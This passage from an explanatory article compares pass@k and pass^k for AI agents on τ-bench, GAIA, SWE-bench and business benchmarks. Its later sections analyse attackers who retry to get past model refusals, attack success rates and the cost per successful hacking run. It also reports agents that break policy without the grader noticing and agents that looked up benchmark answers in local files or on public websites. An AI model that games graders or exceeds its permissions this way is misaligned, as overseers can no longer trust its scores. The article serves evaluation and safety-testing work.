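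Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, varied the requests themselves. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% after Gupta paraphrased the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. This test was also small, with 20 tasks and two trials per configuration, and the model is old. Rabanser and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models, with five paraphrases of each task that imitated casual typing. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web and working with files. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does less damage than in an open-ended search.

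The grader can also pass an agent that broke the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process Mei Davis's return without first getting her explicit consent, which the policy requires, and still end with the correct database. Their results suggest that success on the retail tasks is weak evidence that an agent follows the policy. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. Its score on the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

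To find violations that the database check misses, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the full record of each conversation and look for changes the customer had not authorised, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer had persuaded the agent to break the policy. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common problem. The share of cleaned airline tasks without a violation ranged from 67% to 99%, depending on the agent. These figures include failed runs as well as successful ones, so they do not show how many passing runs contained a violation, and a language model judge also makes mistakes.

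This gap matters more for pass^k than for a single trial. If an agent skips the identity check in every trial and the grader doesn't check for it, the agent can score 100% at any *k*. Likewise, an agent that exceeded its permissions in every trial could score 100% on a safety test that checked only whether it finished its task.

### Outcome consistency

Some users want to know whether repeated runs end alike, regardless of whether they succeed. Rabanser and colleagues call this outcome consistency. For a task with success rate *p*, they define it as:

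outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2*p* − 1)². The score is therefore 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

Two independent runs of a task both succeed or both fail with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and outcome consistency is twice that probability minus one. A score of 0.36 therefore means that two runs would agree 68% of the time, and a score of zero means that they would agree half the time, like two tosses of a fair coin.

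The formula treats success and failure symmetrically, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The table compares three hypothetical agents, and its figures are calculated, not measured.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 7.8% | 0.04 |
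| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Real agents show the same effect. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from τ-bench and GAIA, an agent with an accuracy of 16.7% has an outcome consistency of 0.80, and one with an accuracy of 71.1% has 0.71. Faulty tasks can also raise the consistency score, because an agent marked wrong on all five runs due to an incorrect answer key counts as perfectly consistent. This may be why Rabanser and colleagues found that dropping the faulty airline tasks clearly raised accuracy but did not reliably improve consistency.

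With only five runs per task, the score also tends to be too high. Five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, so the lowest possible score is 0.04. An agent whose true success rate is 50% would average 0.20, although its true consistency is zero. The tracker's maintainers chose the formula knowing that it describes the runs they observed and does not estimate what further runs would show. People can easily forget this when they use the score to predict how an agent will behave after deployment.

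An earlier version of the formula had a more serious problem. With five runs, its variance estimate was a quarter too large, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the calculation replaced with zero. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the final paper.

The older scores are still useful because they amount to the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* seems to list scores of this kind, since every one is a multiple of 1/26. If so, an agent with 78.5% accuracy had mixed results on 13 of the 26 tasks, so it succeeded in all five runs on at most 13. It must have done so on at least ten, or its accuracy would have been lower. Its pass^5 was therefore between 38% and 50%. For the most accurate agent, at 83.1%, the same reasoning gives a pass^5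 between 65% and 77%. The two agents differ by less than five points in accuracy but by at least 15 points in pass^5.

Outcome consistency is misleading for threat models when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. A task on which a model succeeds 1% of the time scores 0.96, which looks like dependable failure, but an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts and a way to recognise success would almost certainly succeed at least once. A task with a 99% success rate also scores 0.96, but an agent that had to succeed 100 times in a row would do so only 37% of the time.

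Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They let practitioners drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their goals. An attacker who needs only one success also benefits from varied attempts.

### Small gains in reliability over 24 months

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues applied to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They ran each of the 26 cleaned airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so any variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They note that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

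Rabanser and colleagues group the measures under four headings. Consistency covers an agent's outcomes, actions and resource use. Robustness is the share of accuracy an agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the violation could do. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

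Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Outcome consistency remained low across the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions across runs but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

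The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the reliability score works. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, whereas the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness, which makes up a third of the score, has little room to rise because it compares each agent with its own normal performance, and even the weakest agent scores at least 0.84. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.81, but consistency only from 0.72 to 0.77. Overall progress on this scale really is slow, but a difference of a few hundredths may combine a large change in one component with almost none in another.

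Something similar may explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Weak models may fail the hard tasks every time, which the formula for outcome consistency counts as consistent. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on a task has become much more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to zero. This explanation is simpler than the one Rabanser and colleagues suggest, which is that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. They make a related point about the hardest GAIA questions, where low accuracy seems to have made some models more consistent.

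The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and in a set of 26 tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points. While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a local file or on public websites, and they blocked access to both. The results are good evidence that higher accuracy did not automatically bring equal gains in consistency among these models, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap or about models released after May 2026.

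### Whether capable models make the distinction unnecessary

One objection is that separate measures of reliability are redundant, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is also perfectly calibrated if it always states complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model and compare it to fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more errors for one group than another.

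They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developers can work on those tasks or avoid using it for them, but they can do neither if it fails on a different set each time. A model may also do well on the benchmark's wording but badly on a slight variation, which its accuracy score would not show.

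The reply is convincing for the agents in the study, such as the two with similar accuracy and very different pass^5. The objection becomes stronger as accuracy approaches 100%, but how much stronger depends on *k*. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 99%. Its pass^8 is 99% if all its failures are on the same 1% of tasks, and 92% if it fails 1% of the time on every task. For many purposes that difference is small enough to ignore. At *k* = 100, the figures are 99% and 37%, so a tester who knew only the agent's accuracy could not tell whether it was likely to succeed at a task a hundred times in a row.

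## How far the two metrics diverge for the same model

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in both pass@k and pass^k. The difference depends on how each model's success rate varies from task to task, because repeating a task changes these scores only if the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails.

### Three models with the same average

The table compares three hypothetical models that each average 50% over a benchmark. The figures are arithmetic and assume independent trials.

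| Success rates | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the other half | 50% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model with a 50% chance of success on every task will almost always solve a given task at least once in eight attempts, but will almost never succeed on all eight. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts change neither metric. The model in the middle row has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at one of its easy tasks, and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts at one of its hard tasks.

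Pass@k counts cases where some attempts succeed and others fail, and pass^k does not, so the difference between them is the probability of such mixed results, averaged over tasks. At *k* = 8, that probability is 99% for the model in the top row, 57% for the one in the middle row and zero for the one in the bottom row.

As *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success, and pass^k approaches the share on which it never fails. The middle model has some chance of both outcomes on every task, so the gap between its two metrics eventually becomes almost as wide as the top model's. At *k* = 50, its pass@k is 99.7% and its pass^k is 0.3%. Over that many attempts, the two metrics stay close only on tasks where the model's success rate is very close to 0% or 100%.

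### Why the average alone gives the wrong answer

Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a model's pass@1 alone, using the formulas for independent trials, assumes that every task has the same success rate. If the rates differ between tasks, this overstates pass@k and understates pass^k for any *k* above one.

The reason is Jensen's inequality. If a function's graph curves upwards, applying it to several numbers and averaging the results gives at least as much as applying it to their average. The chance of *k* successes, *p*^k, curves upwards as *p* rises from 0 to 1, so its average is higher than the average success rate implies. The chance of *k* failures, (1 − *p*)^k, also curves upwards, so complete failure is also more common than the average success rate implies, which makes pass@k lower.

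With two attempts, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the average success rate and *v* the variance of the success rates across tasks, which is the average squared distance from *m*. Then:

pass^2 = *m*² + *v*

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − *m*)² − *v*

Estimating pass^2 or pass@2 from the average success rate alone ignores the variance between tasks, *v*. For the model with success rates of 90% and 10%, *v* is 0.16, so its pass^2 is 41% where the average would give 25%, and its pass@2 is 59% where the average would give 75%. At larger *k*, the average and variance are not enough to calculate either metric, and the number of tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% matters more.

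The errors are in the opposite direction to those from the shortcut in the earlier sections, which puts each task's own measured success rate into the formula. Readers therefore need to know which method produced a published figure before they can correct it.

A benchmark that runs each task once cannot measure the variation, because it records only one success or failure per task. A score of 50% would fit any of the three models in the table.

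### The gap on real software issues

Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten trials per task on SWE-bench Verified, which is enough to compare the formulas with real agents' results. The table shows their results for two model-scaffold pairs, alongside the figures calculated from pass@1 alone.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Measured pass@5 | Pass@5 from the average | Measured pass^5 | Pass^5 from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
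| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Estimates based on the average success rate overstate DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 by 35 percentage points and understate Devstral-2's pass^5 by 39 points. They also imply that either agent would get mixed results from five attempts at a task nearly nine times in ten. The measured chance was 37% for DeepSWE-preview and 27% for Devstral-2, because each agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed many of the tasks.

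Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. They also suggest that Devstral-2's gap is narrower because stronger models tend to use more consistent strategies.

The evidence that Devstral-2 is more consistent than DeepSWE-preview is mixed. Devstral-2 kept 77% of its pass@1 when it had to succeed five times, while DeepSWE-preview kept only 45%, which suggests that Devstral-2 is more consistent. But Devstral-2 also had less room to improve with retries, since it already solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Relative to that room, it gained slightly more than DeepSWE-preview, because five attempts removed 35% of its failures and 28% of DeepSWE-preview's.

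The scaffold also affects the gap. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2's pass@1 was 35.4%, and allowing five attempts added 24.9 percentage points. In nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the same model gained only 12.7 points. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the 24.9 points as the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, but the results section shows that it is the rise from pass@1 to pass@5. The full gap between the two cases is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table above.

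Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token to see how mixed results arise. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair first differed at the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0 and at the 56th at zero. In one example at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists that span several pages. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning and then phrased the next step differently. One searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

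The example shows that a small difference can decide the outcome, but not how often this happens. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, but many tasks still had the same outcome in every run. On those tasks, the agent presumably could either reach a correct answer in several ways or not reach one at all.

### Newer models with similar averages

More recent results show the same effect between models whose averages are almost equal. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to software. Each model had 20 trials per task. A program compared the final database with the correct one and failed any trial with a wrong, missing or extra change. On 30 tasks, a language model also judged whether the agent's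 last message met a specific requirement.

The table covers five of the models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published counts of tasks that each model solved in none of the 20 trials or in all 20.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Solved in all 20 trials | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
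| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 81.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point in pass@1, but Kimi-K3 solved 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, while Astra solved 360. Astra was much more dependable on the tasks it could solve, succeeding in every trial on 231 of them, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 also have similar pass@1 scores and differ in the same way. Calculating from pass@1 alone would give all five models a pass@20 above 99.9% and a pass^20 below 0.1%.

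The unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved in all 20 trials. Li and colleagues say they instead raised each task's measured success rate to the power of 20, which gives higher figures for most models, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, so it hardly distinguishes between weak models. Claude Opus 5's published figure is exactly the share of tasks it solved every time. That would be very surprising under the stated method, since the model passed some trials and failed others on 160 tasks, so its score may be the unbiased estimate.

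It is unclear why Astra's failures are concentrated on the same tasks. Each task accepts only one final state of the database, so a model that consistently interprets a policy differently would fail every time. The set-up may also have limited some models, since the hosted models generally ran with medium reasoning effort and could produce at most 4,096 tokens per response. Twenty failures also don't prove that a task is impossible, because a model with a 14% success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

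As in τ-bench, some of the variation comes from the simulated customer. Li and colleagues used two models to check 19,390 of the customer's replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, and flagged 6.3% of them. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rate may be lower. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% to 23.9% depending on the agent in the conversation, so the differences in consistency may not all come from the agents.

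*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) also found that Astra tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. It tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. The agent analyses factory data in stages and has to stop or change its approach when an early check shows that later results would be invalid. In one task, inspectors disagree so much about which circuit boards are faulty that an analysis of the rejection rate would be meaningless. A task counts as solved only if the agent makes every such decision correctly.

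Each model had three attempts per task. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The published results, summed across task types, show that Astra solved 32 tasks at least once and 28 of them all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 36 at least once but only 19 all three times. Astra's counts imply a pass@1 of about 31%. If it had a 31% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@3 would be 67% and its pass^3 only 3%.

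Three attempts are too few to distinguish a task a model never solves from one it solves 10% of the time. The grading is also strict, because an agent fails if it runs an analysis it should have ruled out, even if its report disregards the result. Experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 15 of the reports had left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. The scores therefore measure how consistently agents follow the correct procedure, and the agents' final conclusions may be better than the scores suggest.

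### When trials share a condition

A model may fail a task every time because of something that all the trials share. The prompt is the most obvious candidate. Peng and colleagues tested this by varying the instructions on 16 tasks that required the agent to stop or change course, each paired with a similar task that required it to continue. The agent attempted each task three times with each version of the instructions.

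Under the standard instructions, Astra made the right choice at 21% of the points where it should have stopped or changed course. Repeating the attempt rarely helped, because its decisions at the tested point differed between attempts on only 4% of the tasks. When Peng and colleagues added a paragraph saying that a justified early stop would count as completing the task, this rate rose from 21% to 70%, and a paraphrase of the paragraph had the same effect. However, Astra's accuracy where it should have continued fell from 81% to 70%.

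The best wording depended on the model. The added paragraph left DeepSeek-v4-pro at 19%, but a plain statement of the statistical rules raised it to 44%. A pass@k measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the success of users who can reword their requests. They may succeed on tasks that the model failed in every trial, and increasing *k* with the original prompt would not have revealed this.

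Shared conditions can also change from one group of trials to the next. Suppose an agent depends on a website that works well on half of all days and badly on the other half. The agent's success rate on a task is 90% on good days and 10% on bad ones, or 50% overall. If all eight attempts are made on the same day, pass@8 is 78.5% and pass^8 is 21.5%. If each attempt is made on a different, randomly chosen day, the attempts are independent and the figures are 99.6% and 0.4%.

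These numbers are the same as in the first table because the mathematics is the same. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general result for trials that share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template or the contents of a cache, but are otherwise independent. Sharing the condition raises pass^k and lowers pass@k compared with the formulas for fully independent trials, unless the condition has no effect on the success rate.

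Testers can overstate or understate an attacker's chances, depending on how they spread their trials over time. If they spread the trials over many days, the formula for independent attempts will overstate the chances of an attacker who has only one afternoon. If they run all the trials in one afternoon, they may choose a bad day and record a success rate of 10%. Even if they repeated the one-afternoon test on many days and averaged the pass@8 results, they would get 78.5%, which is too low for an attacker who can spread eight attempts over several weeks.

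Technical faults make pass@k and pass^k diverge more when they hit trials at random than when they cluster in the same tasks. Li and colleagues count a trial as failed if the model's server returns an error or the test software breaks down. Of the 9,157 conversations they used to check the simulated customer, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in technical errors. If faults hit trials at random at that rate, an agent that otherwise never fails would have a pass^20 of only 87% and a pass@20 of practically 100%. If the same number of faults came from outages that each ruined all 20 trials of a task, both metrics would be 99.3%. Pass@1 would be 99.3% in either case.

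*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a quick check for shared conditions. The tester subtracts the pass^k implied by the average success rate from the measured pass^k, and a large positive difference is a warning that the trials are not independent draws with the same success rate. But variation in task difficulty produces the same difference. DeepSWE-preview's pass^5 is 15 points higher than its average implies, which could happen even if its ten trials of each task were independent.

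A more informative test would compare trials of the same task. If two trials from the same session agree more often than two from different sessions, something about the session is affecting the outcome. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* supports its check only with proofs and simulations, so it doesn't establish how strongly infrastructure correlates the trials of real agents.

### How training changes the gap

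Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks repeatedly and makes the choices that led to success more likely. It is usually meant to raise pass@1, but its effect on pass@k depends on which tasks improve. The table shows calculated figures for three possible outcomes of training a hypothetical model that starts with a 30% success rate on half its tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Stage | Success rates | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
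|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% on half, 0% on half | 15% | 50% |
| More reliable on the same tasks | 90% on half, 0% on half | 45% | 50% |
| Able to solve new tasks | 30% on half, 5% on half | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| More reliable on fewer tasks | 100% on 40%, 0% on 60% | 40% | 40% |

Pass@1 rises in every case, while pass@100 stays level, almost doubles or falls. An attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success gains nothing from the largest increase in pass@1, but gets a good chance on every task from the smallest. A developer who tracked only pass@1 could misjudge how training had changed the risk from repeated attempts.

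Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on some of their business tasks and tested them on others. Pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 32.9% to 53.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, these models had pass@20 scores of 89.4%, 78.5% and 29.2%. Each model's pass@1 after training is still well below its pass@20 before training, so the gains could come entirely from greater reliability on tasks that the model could already sometimes solve.

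The training method makes that explanation plausible. Li and colleagues tested the original models on the candidate training tasks and dropped those with an estimated success rate below 8%, along with the easiest ones. The models attempted each remaining task in groups of eight and learned from differences in success within each group, so they had no difference to learn from when all eight attempts failed. A task with a 1% success rate would produce at least one success in only about 8% of groups, so it would contribute little even if it stayed in the training set.

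That doesn't rule out an increase in pass@20. Practice on moderately difficult tasks could teach a model to recover from tool errors, for example, which might help it with tasks it had never solved. Li and colleagues report only pass@1 for the trained models, so we can't tell from their results whether training enabled the models to solve new tasks or left them unable to solve some they could solve before.

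Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much a comparison between a model and its further-trained version can depend on temperature. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra reinforcement learning in the R2E-Gym scaffold. In that scaffold, with each model at its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 was 34.4% and Qwen3-32B's was 23.9%. At a temperature of zero, DeepSWE-preview scored lower, with 19.2% compared with 22.3%. In the nano-agent scaffold, it still scored higher at zero, with 20.4% compared with 16.4%.

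A fair test of whether training raises pass@1 more than pass@k would therefore need to run the original and trained models many times on the same tasks, at several temperatures. It would also need a *k* large enough to capture tasks that the original model rarely solves. At *k* = 5, a task with a 1% success rate has about a 5% chance of being solved, so a test with few attempts could miss the tasks on which the two models differ most.

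## Threats that need only one success

Pass@k fits an attacker who can retry easily, recognise a success and do harm with a single one. These conditions often hold for cyberattacks aimed at many systems and for repeated attempts to get a prohibited answer from a model that usually refuses. In both cases, a low success rate per attempt can still mean a serious risk.

### Many targets

Irregular describes criminals with limited resources who attack many systems and don't need to succeed every time. A failed attack often leaves the target unchanged, so the attacker can try the same route again. The attackers are hard to identify, so failure has few consequences for them. Defenders have to pick out real threats from a mass of failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attacks do.

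The chance of at least one success can depend on whether an attacker spreads attempts across many targets or repeats them on one. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system for half of all systems, and no chance for the rest. An attacker who picks one system at random and makes 20 attempts has a 44% chance of at least one success. An attacker who makes one attempt at each of 20 randomly chosen systems has a 64% chance, because some of the 20 will almost certainly be vulnerable.

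A benchmark's pass@20 corresponds to the 44%, since the tester repeats each task 20 times. This figure understates the danger from an attacker who doesn't care which system they break into. The model's average success rate (5% in this example) and the number of targets are enough to calculate that attacker's chance of success. Calculating from the average overstates pass@k for repeated attempts at the same task, but it is correct for this attacker.

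### Expected cost per success

An attacker who can retry as often as they like still pays for every attempt. Irregular therefore proposes that testers report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It gives results for a leading model on two of its own challenges, one involving a program that uses encryption incorrectly and another that requires moving between machines in a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw.

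The last two columns of the table are arithmetic and assume independent runs at the average cost.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success | Chance of success in 10 runs | Chance of success with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | 16% | 99% |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | 35% | 64% |

At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who stops after the first success needs about 59 runs on average, which cost $224. An attacker with exactly $224 to spend could afford 58 runs and would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A hundred runs would cost $381 and raise that chance to about 82%. Reaching 95% would take 175 runs and cost $667.

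Evaluators can also avoid an arbitrary choice of *k* by dividing an attacker's budget by the cost of a run. Wei and colleagues list five earlier evaluations that used values of 3, 5, 10, 12 and 30, and no fact about real attackers favors any one of these. A budget is easier to justify because investigators know something about what different criminals can afford.

Comparing challenges at equal budgets instead of equal numbers of runs can reverse the result. With ten runs each, the model is about twice as likely to solve the network challenge as the encryption challenge. With $1,000 for each, it is much more likely to solve the encryption challenge, because that budget pays for 262 encryption runs but only 24 network runs. A tester who compared models at equal budgets might find that an older, cheaper model gives an attacker a better chance of success for the same money. Irregular adds that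 if a new model cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000, the danger would grow even if the success rate stayed the same.

The cost per run depends partly on when the tester gives up. Successful runs on the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal. Failed runs continued to a limit of 1,000 steps for this challenge and 100 for the encryption challenge. If every successful run finished within $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, a quarter of the published figure.

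The estimates can also be very uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost per success could range from about $190 to $38,000. More runs would narrow these ranges, but at $40 each they soon become expensive for the tester too.

Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up on a challenge that the model never solved. The rule of three from the section on pass@k turns that amount into a probable lower bound on the expected cost per success. If all *n* runs fail, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent. An unsuccessful test that cost $10,000 therefore suggests an expected cost above roughly $3,300, and one that cost $2 suggests a cost above 67 cents.

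Irregular acknowledges several limits. An experienced group that has already built its own tools may pay less per attempt than the tester, while a beginner who can't reproduce the tester's set-up may pay more. A challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, so testers could publish token counts as well as prices. Test environments often lack the active defences and monitoring of live systems, and these protections can raise the cost of an attack as well as lower its success rate. Irregular suggests adding a safety margin for attackers with better or cheaper methods.

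Irregular also says that a challenge with a low success rate but a manageable cost should count as "practically solved". This is reasonable for the criminals it describes, who attack many targets. It does not hold for attacks that a single failure can end, which Irregular excludes. The cost of running a model is also only part of the cost of a real operation.

### Targets that reset and targets that don't

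More attempts help only if each one starts from the same position. Wei and colleagues separate environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. They measured how much a small budget could improve a hacking agent in each, using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model. The agent had to find hidden text in each of 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The standard agent solved 58% in a single attempt.

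The best method raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to over 81%, using less than $36 of computing time (eight hours on one high-end graphics processor). The improvement was largest where the agent could start again after failing. In that setting, Wei and colleagues compared the method's pass@k with the baseline's pass@1, so part of the gain comes from counting retries. Counting retries is appropriate for an attacker working on a private copy of a program, but it would exaggerate the danger to a live system that allows only one attempt.

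Wei and colleagues also had the model revise its instructions after each failure, which was a more effective use of the money than retrying alone. This solved more puzzles than the same number of independent attempts, so a pass@k based on fresh starts understated what a simple change could achieve. Adding more independent attempts still helped, but with smaller gains each time.

Some methods helped single attempts at the expense of repeated ones. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Moderate training improved its results on the test puzzles at every *k* they measured. Doubling the training raised pass@1 on the puzzles used for training but made the model's attempts less varied, which lowered pass@k at larger *k*. An attacker with one chance at a live target might therefore want a different version of the model than an attacker who can retry.

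They conclude that testers need to assess risk separately in the two environments. If the target resets, an attacker with little money can improve the odds during the attack. If it doesn't, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which usually takes more computing power.

Wei and colleagues also recommend raising the number of attempts until the score stops improving. This may be hard in practice, because tasks with very low success rates can keep raising pass@k long after the curve appears flat. Plotting success against cost avoids the need to find an end point. Wei suggests in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that such measurements could also help courts decide whether a developer should have foreseen a harmful modification, since they show how easily someone could make it.

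The experiment used a fairly small model from 2024 and easy puzzles with perfect automatic checking. It is good evidence that single-attempt scores can miss improvements that take little effort, but the size of the gain may differ considerably for current models and real systems.

### Getting past a safeguard

Someone who wants a prohibited answer can keep asking until the model gives one. If the model runs on their own computer, nobody else sees the failed attempts. A company that hosts a model can limit retries by looking for repeated attempts and closing the account.

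An attacker can easily see whether the model has refused, but may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. Pass@k in a safeguard test therefore measures the chance of getting an answer that the tester counts as harmful, and the chance of getting one that works may be lower.

Testers can score the same attempts from the attacker's side or the safeguard's side. Over any *k* attempts at a request, the safeguard either holds every time or lets at least one through, so, as noted earlier, the two scores add up to one:

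attacker's pass@k = 1 − safeguard's pass^k

An attacker's pass@k equals one minus the safeguard's pass^k, even if the attempts are not independent, because the attacker has no successes only when the safeguard holds on all k attempts. The estimators have the same relation, since the fraction that the pass@k formula subtracts from one is the estimate of the safeguard's pass^k. The relation also holds for averages over many requests.

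A high refusal rate may offer little protection when an attacker can try many times. To have a 95% chance of withstanding 1,000 independent attempts at a request, a safeguard could fail on no more than about one attempt in 19,500.

The developer and the attacker must judge success by the same standard. If the developer counts a partial answer as a refusal but the attacker finds it useful, the developer's pass^k will overstate the protection.

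### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure for these attacks is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that, despite the name, studies often report the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A goal is usually one prohibited request. If a study counts a goal as achieved when any attempt succeeds, it can raise the rate by making more attempts.

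Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had a single answer. A request that gets through only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 independent attempts. The two success rates therefore measure different things and can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment.

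Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve against Llama 2 7B Chat. They made 50 plain attempts at each of 160 requests, with no attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported that 31% succeeded in one plain attempt, and that the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But anyone who claims that a method works after many attempts first needs to show that it beats simple repetition.

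Another experiment varied the settings that control how the model chooses its words. The average success rate on one attempt stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests that got through at least once in 49 attempts differed substantially. In some settings, more requests had a small chance of success rather than almost none, which barely affects the average but has a large effect on pass@k.

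Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the judge may make different mistakes with different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates could still be 60% and 46% if the judge flagged as successful 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures for one model, but 76% and 16% for the other.

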